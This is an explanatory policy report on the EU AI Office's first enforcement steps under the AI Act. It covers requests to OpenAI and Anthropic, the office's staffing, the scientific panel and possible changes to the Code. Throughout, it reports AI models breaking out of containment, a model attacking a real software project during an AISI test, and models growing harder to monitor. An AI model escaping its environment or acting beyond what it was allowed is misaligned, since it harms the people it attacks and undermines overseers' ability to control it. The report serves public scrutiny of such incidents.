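In August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 9 October she said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission asked them whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of, and also asked about external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

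Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, according to Constantin, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies in November for more information about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

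These questions fit the stronger legal arguments. When a company says what it has changed since the summer, it is describing its conduct after 2 August and the models it sells now, so the Commission does not first have to win the dispute about research.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. Two days later, nearly five months after OpenAI's disclosure, Stanciuc quoted a spokesperson for the Commission as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

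AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the Act strong enough because it carries the threat of large fines or even bans. Critics inside the EU have complained about the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on EU leaders to use every step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations.

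The letter's second point is more important, because almost all public knowledge of the Hugging Face incident comes from the company responsible and its victim. The Commission's questions also rely on companies' own reports, and a company can list only the escapes it has noticed. Anthropic found its three by searching its records, and a provider that has not searched can truthfully say it knows of none.

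### Can the AI Office test for cyber offence itself?

The AI Office had about 140 staff in June, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Those 40 must handle all four specified risks, every signatory's Frameworks and Model Reports, and the incidents. Testing for cyber offence needs its own specialists to build practice networks, judge whether an exploit is new, and work out why a run failed.

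In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, with a separate lot for cyber offence. ENISA also supports the Commission department that includes the office.

The Act's scientific panel of independent experts has 60 members, appointed in June 2026 for two years, whose fields include cyber offence, according to the European Commission. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code, and Kamilė Lukošiūtė, co-author of the critique of hacking tests as a measure of real-world risk. The panel contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 23 November it discussed what its first work on cyber risk should cover.

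The panel can also issue an alert about a model by a simple majority. The Commission can respond by requesting information, evaluating the model or asking for measures, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert could be particularly useful for a specialised hacking model below the computing threshold, because it can lead the Commission to designate it.

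The Commission may appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, but it normally needs an open call or a procurement procedure to appoint other experts. In either case, it must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the model's provider or any other provider in at least the previous twelve months. This sensible protection may exclude some of the best candidates, because AI companies hire many of the specialists who test advanced models. For example, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident under an agreement with OpenAI.

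An evaluation by the AI Office would also need better isolation than some of this year's tests had. A model attacked a real software project during a test by AISI, one of the world's most experienced public testers, and the AI Office plans to examine the same models with fewer people. Before the office asks a provider for a version of a model without safeguards, it should be able to show that its own practice network meets the standard it is now setting for companies.

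The Code may also need changes. The third draft proposed a first review after two years, which would be mid-2027 if counted from publication. The most useful amendment would extend the cyber item to accidents, which the weapons item already covers. That would make clear that signatories must assess an agent that attacks without a human attacker behind it.
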